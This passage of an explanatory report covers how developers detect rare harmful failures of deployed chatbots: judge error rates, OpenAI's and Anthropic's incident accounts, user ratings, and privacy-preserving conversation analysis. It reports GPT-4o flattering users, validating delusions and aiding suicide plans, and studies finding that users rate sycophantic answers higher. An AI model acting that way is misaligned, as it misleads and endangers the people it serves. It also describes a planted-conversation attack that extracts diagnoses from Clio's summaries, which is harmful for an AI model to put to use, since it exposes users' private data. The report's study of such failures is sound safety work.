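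The formula's result depends heavily on the error rates, which a team can only estimate by having people read conversations. If the actual false positive rate were 0.1 percent but the team estimated it at 0.09 percent, the formula would give about twice the true prevalence. With an estimate of 0.11 percent, it would give a negative number. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read about 380,000 harmless conversations.

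Reading the 1,090 flagged conversations and counting the real cases takes much less work, but it leaves out the cases the judge missed. There are ten of these among the roughly 999,000 conversations the judge passed, or about one in 100,000. By the 3/*p* rule, someone would have to read about 300,000 of those passed conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The team could instead test the judge on harmful conversations that the team has written or already found, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones the judge misses.

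*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) shows how much work this can take. A language model labelled conversations between programmers as toxic or non-toxic, and a second program selected the labels most likely to be wrong for people to check. To find out what this process missed, reviewers also read 4,800 of the remaining conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic. Four of them, or 0.083 percent, were toxic. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.023 to 0.213 percent, so even with a sample of that size, the upper limit was still about nine times the lower one.

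A team that wants only a general accuracy score needs far fewer labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy within a range ten percentage points wide. That could be adequate for judging whether a chatbot answers questions about opening hours well, but it is too imprecise to measure a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

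Teams don't always apply the correction. The system described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* reports the uncorrected figure until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the imaginary judge above, the false positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured prevalence, so the correction would be needed from the start.

A judge's error rates can also change when the model it is judging changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On a set of biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 on answers from one model and only 0.18 on answers from another. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct the results for both models, the estimate could rank the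 less accurate model higher with high confidence. A developer who checked a judge on last year's model and then used it to approve this year's could make the same mistake. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model, which requires reading more answers.

### OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare case of a company publishing estimates of this kind from real use. The company estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the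 time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this came to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It also said its system had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

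That is also the company's estimate for messages about psychosis or mania. The imaginary judge described above would flag ten times as many messages even if no user were unwell, so OpenAI must have used a stricter method or corrected its results. It did not publish the system's error rates or a range for the estimates. If half of the 560,000 users it counted were false positives and it missed nobody, the true number would be 280,000. If it had no false positives but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be about 1.1 million.

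The estimates also describe users' distress rather than the model's failures, which would be harmful or inadequate replies. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in recent conversations about severe mental health symptoms, but it didn't say how common such replies were before or after. The reduction could be from 20 percent of replies in these conversations to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

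The company published results from more than a thousand deliberately difficult test conversations, in which the updated model met its standards 92 percent of the time and the previous version 27 percent. It warned that these rates were not representative of ordinary use. Mental health clinicians who rated the models' replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so some replies that a judge counts as failures would seem good to another expert.

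## What do user complaints and ratings reveal, and what do they miss?

Users see far more of a model's answers than any reviewer could. The pharmacist in the earlier example checks 20 of the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations, while customers see all of them. If customers always recognised and reported bad answers, the chain would need little other monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three incidents in which their users complained.

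### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it scored the model's answers in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

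OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI had also relied on users' approval to train the model, so judging the result by that same approval was unlikely to expose a mistake in the training.

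OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Feedback was much more useful after the full release than during the small test.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

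The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* report, says that in March OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Times* report, the chatbot was validating delusions and even helping with suicide plans. An employee who sorted messages into praise and complaints would probably have filed these emails as praise and missed the warning. The emails came weeks before the April update, so withdrawing that update can't have solved the whole problem.

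### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one bug initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour.

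By then two more bugs had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The other was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A model chooses each word from a list of probable ones, and this bug sometimes removed the most probable word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. The reports also contradicted each other, because a routing bug that sent a user to the wrong server tended to send that user's follow-up messages there too. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others got none. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic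 change.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. To reproduce the bugs, engineers needed the conversations in which they had occurred, but privacy controls limited access, especially to conversations that users had not reported. The controls protected people who had never agreed to let engineers read their messages, but they also slowed the repair. A thumbs-down report therefore gave engineers an example they were allowed to examine, as well as adding to the count of complaints.

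Full access would not have made every bug easy to find. The compiler bug depended on what the computer had run just before and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the faulty code there as a precaution.

Anthropic then developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also began checking outputs for unexpected characters before release. These measures don't require engineers to read users' conversations, because Anthropic can send its own questions through the live system. The company also planned better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

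### The decline of Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes.

The first was a deliberate change. In March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the model did by default, because long waits could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company eventually reversed the change. The complaints showed how much users minded a loss of quality that the company had already measured.

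Later that month, Anthropic tried to save users money by removing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every later step, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

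In April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests and withdrew the instruction after one showed a 3 percent drop in performance.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one reason Anthropic's own checks caught none of these problems was that its staff used different versions of the program than customers did. Anthropic's account only partly supports this. The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, so many evidently had not. An experiment that ran only on internal systems also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. But engineers tested public versions too and still missed the bug, because an unrelated display change hid it in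 most sessions. The different versions don't explain the other two problems either, since Anthropic had chosen to reduce the reasoning and had tested the word limit too narrowly.

Customers were angry about Anthropic's response as well as the decline in Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic initially implied nothing was wrong, and that some users felt "gaslit". Many suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic said that the decline had specific technical causes and that it never deliberately makes its models worse. Users were right that the tool had declined, but they had little way of finding out why.

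At least one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, went beyond complaining and analysed 6,852 files of Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from doing research first to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gives. Someone with thousands of traces can look for patterns that a single complaint would not show.

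Anthropic credited users who sent reports through the program or posted examples that others could reproduce. It also promised broader tests whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and more gradual releases of any change that might make the model less capable.

### Do these cases tell us about harmful failures?

The table shows how long each problem lasted, according to the companies.

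| Problem | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 |
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 to 16 on Anthropic's own services and Google Cloud; not yet complete on Amazon Bedrock when Anthropic published its account | At least 30 |
| Claude's replies contained stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
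| The compiler removed probable words | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code had a word limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The two Anthropic incidents were about quality, and neither account mentions an injury. But poor code can become a hazard. A security executive quoted by Nolan warned that inexperienced programmers would miss Claude's mistakes and put serious defects into working software.

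The obstacles to diagnosis would be much the same for a harmful failure. Reports would still be hard to separate from ordinary complaints, tests could still be too narrow, and privacy controls would still restrict engineers' access to the conversations they wanted to see. But Claude Code's users had unusual advantages. They were often skilled programmers who used the tool heavily, they could run the code to see whether it worked, and many of them had the same problem at the same time. A parent who asks a pharmacy's AI assistant one question about a dose has none of these advantages. The times in the table are therefore probably too short for a rare, harmful failure.

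Severe failures could take fewer complaints to detect. One report of a forgetful coding session looks like noise, but one credible report that an assistant recommended an adult dose for a child should be enough to start an investigation, if someone notices it among all the others.

### Few users report anything

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 programmers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 0.6 percent of turns. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users rated less than 2 percent of the reports a research tool for scientists produced. These figures include ratings of both good and bad answers, so they don't show what share of failures people report.

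Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design* to find out why they gave so little feedback. When a conversation went wrong, many rephrased the question, started again, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves. Some knew an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. Others were in a hurry and didn't check. Four of the five inexperienced users indicated that they hadn't known they could give feedback. This group used chatbots for medical help, among other things, so the people with the most serious questions may be among the least likely to report a bad answer.

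Better interface design can improve user feedback. Researchers built a chatbot interface that made feedback easier to give, and 20 participants gave more and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. However, people may make more effort in a study than in everyday use.

A developer might wait weeks for the first user report of a harmful failure. Suppose a service handles 50,000 requests a day, one request in 20,000 leads to a harmful failure, and users report 1 percent of those failures. The service then has 2.5 failures a day but receives only one report every 40 days on average, so about 100 failures will typically have happened by the time the first report arrives. If the failures are independent, there is a 5 percent chance that no report arrives in the first 120 days, by which time there would be about 300 failures.

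The report would also be easy to overlook among the ratings. If users rated 0.6 percent of requests, as in the Google study, the service would receive 300 ratings a day, or 12,000 in 40 days. A team that waited for three similar reports before investigating would wait 120 days on average. If the team deleted unreported conversations after 30 days, by then it would have records of only about the last 75 failures. If users reported 10 percent of failures instead of 1 percent, the average wait for the first report would fall to four days.

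### Users may like a harmful answer

Even if everyone rated every answer, some harmful failures would get good ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 user-rated Claude interactions by their potential to give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. Interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

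Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation. They were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, which those users often said they regretted. People can give a bad rating for harm they recognise, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may give a good rating to the chatbot that confirmed it.

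This evidence is limited because it includes only people who chose to give a rating, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and the software sometimes misclassified conversations. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer.

The mix of people who give ratings can also change over time. Worrying conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes. Fewer people would then have complained about those mistakes, leaving worrying conversations as a larger share of the sample. A company could mistake such a change for its model getting worse.

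Experiments can avoid some of these problems by showing people different answers and comparing their reactions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality than other answers, and trusted the flattering model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than other participants to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

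Users can also rate an assistant lower for being objective. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective assistant an average of 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for an ordinary one. A developer who relied only on these ratings would choose the ordinary assistant.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike extreme flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Participants rated responses more highly as they became more supportive, but less highly once they became openly flattering. If this is typical, ratings could help a developer catch blatant flattery, but milder flattery could still get good ratings and might stay in a product for much longer.

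### Some people have no button to press

Ratings come from users, but a model can also harm people who never use it. For example, a mother might rate an answer on a pharmacy's website, but her four-year-old can't report being harmed by it. One case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, involved an automated personnel system that dismissed employees without human oversight. The user was the employer, who may have been satisfied with the system.

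In some of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude told users that another person in their lives was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised them what to do about the relationship. The person it described had no chance to correct the account. Complaints and ratings could miss this kind of failure, because the user might have given the answer a thumbs-up and nobody else would have known there was anything to report.

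Sometimes nobody reads the output. A Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they use the tool themselves, but that in an automated process it can stay hidden until several tasks later. By then, it may be hard to tell which step went wrong.

People without a feedback button can still complain to the deployer, a journalist, a court or a regulator, but only if they know that a model was involved. A dismissed employee may never learn that.

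### What can developers learn from feedback?

A thumbs-down shows someone was unhappy, but not why. Users often reveal more in their next message, for example by correcting the model or angrily repeating a request. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feelings in the Google programmers' messages. It found them in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Its labels matched human judgment 75 percent of the time. The researchers warn that the method measures users' perceptions, since a person can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. It also requires software to scan private conversations.

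Researchers disagree about whether such comments can improve a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is more useful than it appears, because model judges often fail to recognise the improvements it produces. They asked language models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the larger of the two main models fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the comment and 70 percent without it, and the smaller model did so 53 and 26 percent of the time. For cases where only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, they asked a model judge which revision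 was better. The judge chose the one based on the comment in 34 percent of the larger model's cases and 54 percent of the smaller model's.

The results on real conversations are less certain than these figures suggest, because a model judge also decided whether each problem was fixed. After correcting for chance, the judge's agreement with a human on those conversations was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.81 on answers in which the researchers had planted errors, and the comments helped there too. A developer who acts on a complaint should therefore be cautious about letting a model judge decide whether the correction worked.

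Not every critical comment points to a failure. In the same study, a model classified only about 48 percent of the critical comments as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and the rest as personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe after asking only for a pasta dish.

### Many developers give feedback low priority

User feedback can help developers detect failures only if they collect it. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They analysed 16 interviews and surveyed 86 practitioners about the steps they took to deal with AI failures. On a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"), collecting users' feedback about failures averaged 2.86, the lowest score of any practice in the survey. The highest was 3.25,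 for ensuring the quality of data. Of the respondents, 12.8 percent said they never collected user feedback about failures.

The gap between the scores is fairly small, and most respondents collected some feedback. The survey included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so developers may neglect other ones even more.

The score was low partly because developers often saw collecting feedback as outside a software engineer's job. But even some open-source developers who ran whole projects themselves said they released their software "as is" and rarely went back to users' comments. If developers don't collect complaints and pass them on, the company that trained the model may never hear about the failures.

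## Can developers learn from conversations that they may not read?

Conversations may contain evidence of a failure even when users don't complain about it. Privacy rules can bar engineers from reading the conversations, but software can process them and give engineers less revealing information, such as a summary of what many conversations have in common or a copy of a single failure's trace without the private details.

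### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio first extracts features of each conversation. Some, such as the number of messages, need only a simple program. For others, a small language model answers a fixed question, such as what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out private details. If the mother in the earlier example had asked Claude about fever medicine, the model might have answered that the user wanted to know how much to give a child.

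Clio then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers. A larger model reads a sample of the answers from each group and writes a title and a short description, such as "Give dosing advice for children's medicines". Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions for private details, and Clio removes any group whose description contains them. Analysts see only the descriptions, the size of each group and totals for features such as language. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

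To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 percent. Accuracy on the ordinary topics was above 92 percent in every language tested, which included Afrikaans but not Zulu. Reviewers also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96 percent accurate. Most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

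These tests measured whether Clio could sort conversations by topic. Identifying a wrong dose is a different task, and Clio has no approved leaflet to check the answer against.

A model graded material from 5,000 conversations for privacy on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10 percent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries of individual conversations and none of the group descriptions. The model graded 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly. However, Anthropic made the unsafe examples by inserting fictional private details into safe ones, and real leaks may be harder to spot.

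### What Anthropic found with it

Clio is good at finding misuse that is spread over many accounts. In one case, it found a large group of conversations from different accounts that all contained requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but they were all part of a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also found accounts that used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

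Anthropic also used Clio to find faults in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how worrying each group of conversations was, then looked for groups where the classifiers' results didn't match the score. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

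For safety work, though, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final audit and can link the results to individual accounts, which only a few authorised staff may see. In all three misuse cases, staff with permission to read flagged conversations investigated further before the company acted, using the summaries to choose which ones to read.

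Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. The pharmacy's problem is common enough to form a group, since an error in 0.4 percent of 10,000 daily conversations occurs 40 times a day. But if Clio groups conversations by what the user wanted, it will put right and wrong answers about children's doses in the same group. An analyst could separate them by asking whether each reply took the child's age into account, but would think to ask this only if they already partly suspected the failure.

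### Can a summary give someone away?

Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack meant to make those models fail. They ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to get the target's diagnosis included in a published description.

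With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease in up to 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for an educated guess without the summaries. Other models leaked more. These runs included only about 1,000 other conversations, and larger sets gave much better protection. With 100,000 conversations, the attack identified the disease for only 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. But it was never wrong in those cases, so an attacker could be confident of the result.

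Across all the models tested, the final audit flagged none of 163 descriptions that had given away a diagnosis, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that the symptoms were common. As with incident reports, leaving out names was not enough to protect privacy.

### A mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy offers protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Take two sets of conversations, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes the mother's conversation and the other does not. A method *M* that produces summaries is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *S*,

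Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. In other words, adding or removing her conversation can change the probability of any result only slightly, so the result reveals little about whether she was there or what she wrote. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.04, no result can be more than about 4 percent likelier with her conversation than without it. The δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and can be zero.

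Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. It groups them much as Clio does, but adds random noise to the grouping and to the size of each group. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. The model that writes the group's description receives only those keywords, so it can't repeat private details from the conversations. *SHIP* (2026), a newer method for the same task, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio.

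The noise makes the summaries less informative. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of conversations. Urania's summaries covered 72 percent of the topics in the copy's summaries at the loosest privacy setting, but only 8 percent at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting offers fairly weak privacy, since its parts add up to an ε of about 5, which allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared. Small topics are the most likely to be lost, which makes it harder to find a failure that affects 2 percent of customers.

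A model judge chose Urania's summaries over the copy's in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, but when it scored the summaries separately, both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With a very weak guarantee (an ε of 25), the share of extracted diagnoses that were correct fell from 100 percent to between 15 and 51 percent, depending on the model. With an ε of 50, the share was 58 percent or more. Kairouz helped design Urania, so the comparison was not neutral, but the mathematics would lead one to expect this result.

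The guarantee covers only what the system publishes. The company still stores the conversations, and a model still reads them. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations gets weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. Liu and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

With enough data, much stronger privacy is practical. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. Their total ε was at most 0.04, and nobody looked at any of the images or prompts. They still found, for instance, that nearly 80 percent of conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people.

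The size of a count matters because the noise doesn't grow with it. A common way to protect a count is to add a random number whose typical size is about 1/ε, or 25 if ε is 0.04. An error of 25 hardly affects a count of 400,000, but it could badly distort a count of 40 wrong doses. Combinations of features are even harder to count. According to *SHIP*, most earlier work counts each feature separately. A developer might then learn how many messages were in Zulu and how many replies gave an adult dose, but not how many replies to Zulu messages gave an adult dose.

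### Sharing summaries with outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) identifies them as a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions and received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

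The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when seeking professional guidance, especially on legal or financial matters. This finding helps diagnose hazards because it suggests where a wrong answer could do the most damage, though it doesn't show how often the answers were wrong.

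Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it, and removed or redacted 1.9 percent of the groups for Stanford, 3.3 percent for Oxford and 1.8 percent for METR, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). These groups contained 3.0 to 4.3 percent of the conversations in each study. Anthropic told the partners why it had removed each group. It shared most descriptions of misuse, but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. There is a good reason to keep these methods secret, but an outsider would need some of the same details to judge how well the safeguards work.

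Anthropic also withdrew the results of one Oxford question, which the percentages above exclude, because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The partners had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and because of this distribution shift, some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's data.

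Anthropic advises its partners that if a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in every one, so the researcher should offer "nothing notable" as an answer. The model also tends to exaggerate in its descriptions. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends against using these groups to estimate how common harm is. It suggests sorting conversations into fixed categories instead, but this brings back the errors of model judges. It adds that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to topics and not to judgments about Claude's behaviour.

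A team at Imperial College London tested the privacy of the published results by trying for two weeks to identify users from them. The team identified none, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Whether this settles the matter depends on what an attacker can do. Anthropic assumed an attacker who is an outsider and works only from published material. It considers planted conversations impractical because an attacker wouldn't know when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask, and the planted text would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that partners, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance, and that some malicious actors already create conversations at very large scale. The low success rate in their largest experiment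 supports Anthropic's view that the attack is difficult, but an audit that assumes no one plants conversations can't show that planting them would fail.

The studies also excluded all business customers. If the pharmacy chain had built its assistant on Claude, the studies would have included none of its conversations.

### Generated stand-ins for private data

Engineers who want to fix a fault usually look at examples, and a description of a group is a poor substitute. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early way around this by generating artificial examples that resemble the private ones. The team, at Google, worked on models that learn from data on people's phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting adjustments, so engineers never see what people typed.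 The team used the same process, with differential privacy, to train a second model that could generate examples.

Researchers tested the idea on two faults they had planted. One joined the first two words of 10 percent of sentences, as if "I have" were a single word. An engineer would notice a rise in unknown words but couldn't look at them. Before the fault, programming terms such as "regex" came at the top of the generator's own list of likely unknown words. Afterward, "i have" and "i am" came at the top, which made the cause easy to see.

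The other fault inverted the light and dark parts of handwriting images on half of the phones. The team trained one generator on data from users for whom the handwriting software worked well and another on data from those for whom it worked badly. The first generator produced normal characters, and the second produced inverted ones.

Both faults were widespread, and the team already knew what to look for. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more work for bugs that affect only a small amount of data. The image test also gave practically no privacy, because it had only 3,400 simulated users. The team calculated that a population of two million would allow an ε of about 1.5 to 2.4. If a pharmacy had only a few thousand Zulu-speaking customers, a generator that protected their privacy well might not learn how they write.

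### Customer B's records

Sometimes an engineer has to explain one particular failure. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a trace someone must share for that purpose. In its main example, an agent should return 64 records that belong to customer A but returns 16 that belong to customer B. To diagnose this, an engineer needs to know that the records belong to the wrong customer, but not who either customer is.

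The researchers prepared several versions of the trace. Pattern redaction replaces anything that looks like an email address, account number or phone number with a placeholder. Field redaction deletes whole fields, such as the record's owner. A diagnostic program then read each version and chose a repair from a list of permitted changes. A separate trusted system applied the repair to a copy of the workflow, ran it again and checked the output.

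Ordinary redaction failed in both respects. It hid the owners, so the program couldn't detect the problem, changed nothing, and left B's 16 records in the output. Redaction also missed an encoded copy of A's email address in a notification, and a simple matching program could decode it and identify A.

Two other methods kept the necessary evidence. With comparison facts, the software that prepares the trace compares the identities itself and reports only that none of the records belong to the requested customer. With consistent pseudonyms, it replaces each identity with a code that stays the same throughout the run. The request might then mention customer K7 while the records belong to M2, which shows the mismatch without revealing either name. In both cases, the program corrected the filter and the agent returned A's 64 records.

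The table gives results for the main test of 240 runs, 210 of which had a planted fault. "Customer identified" means the matching program picked the right customer from a list of 32, with no tie.

| Version of the trace | Correct output at the end (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer identified (of 240 runs) | Customer's full identifier or email recovered (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 65 | 240 |
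| Pattern redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Field redaction | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Technical measurements only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The original trace is not safer than the redacted ones, although it may look safer in the third column. It exposed the customer in every run, but it often exposed other customers too, so the matching program ended in a tie. Pattern redaction removed many of those other names but left the right one, so the program could pick it out.

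The output was already correct in 20 of the faulty runs, so the best methods repaired 190 and the two kinds of redaction repaired 120. The 70 repairs lost to redaction included all 60 cases in which an agent had returned the wrong customer's records or mixed several customers' records together. Redaction therefore interfered most with diagnosing privacy failures, the ones a company would most want to fix.

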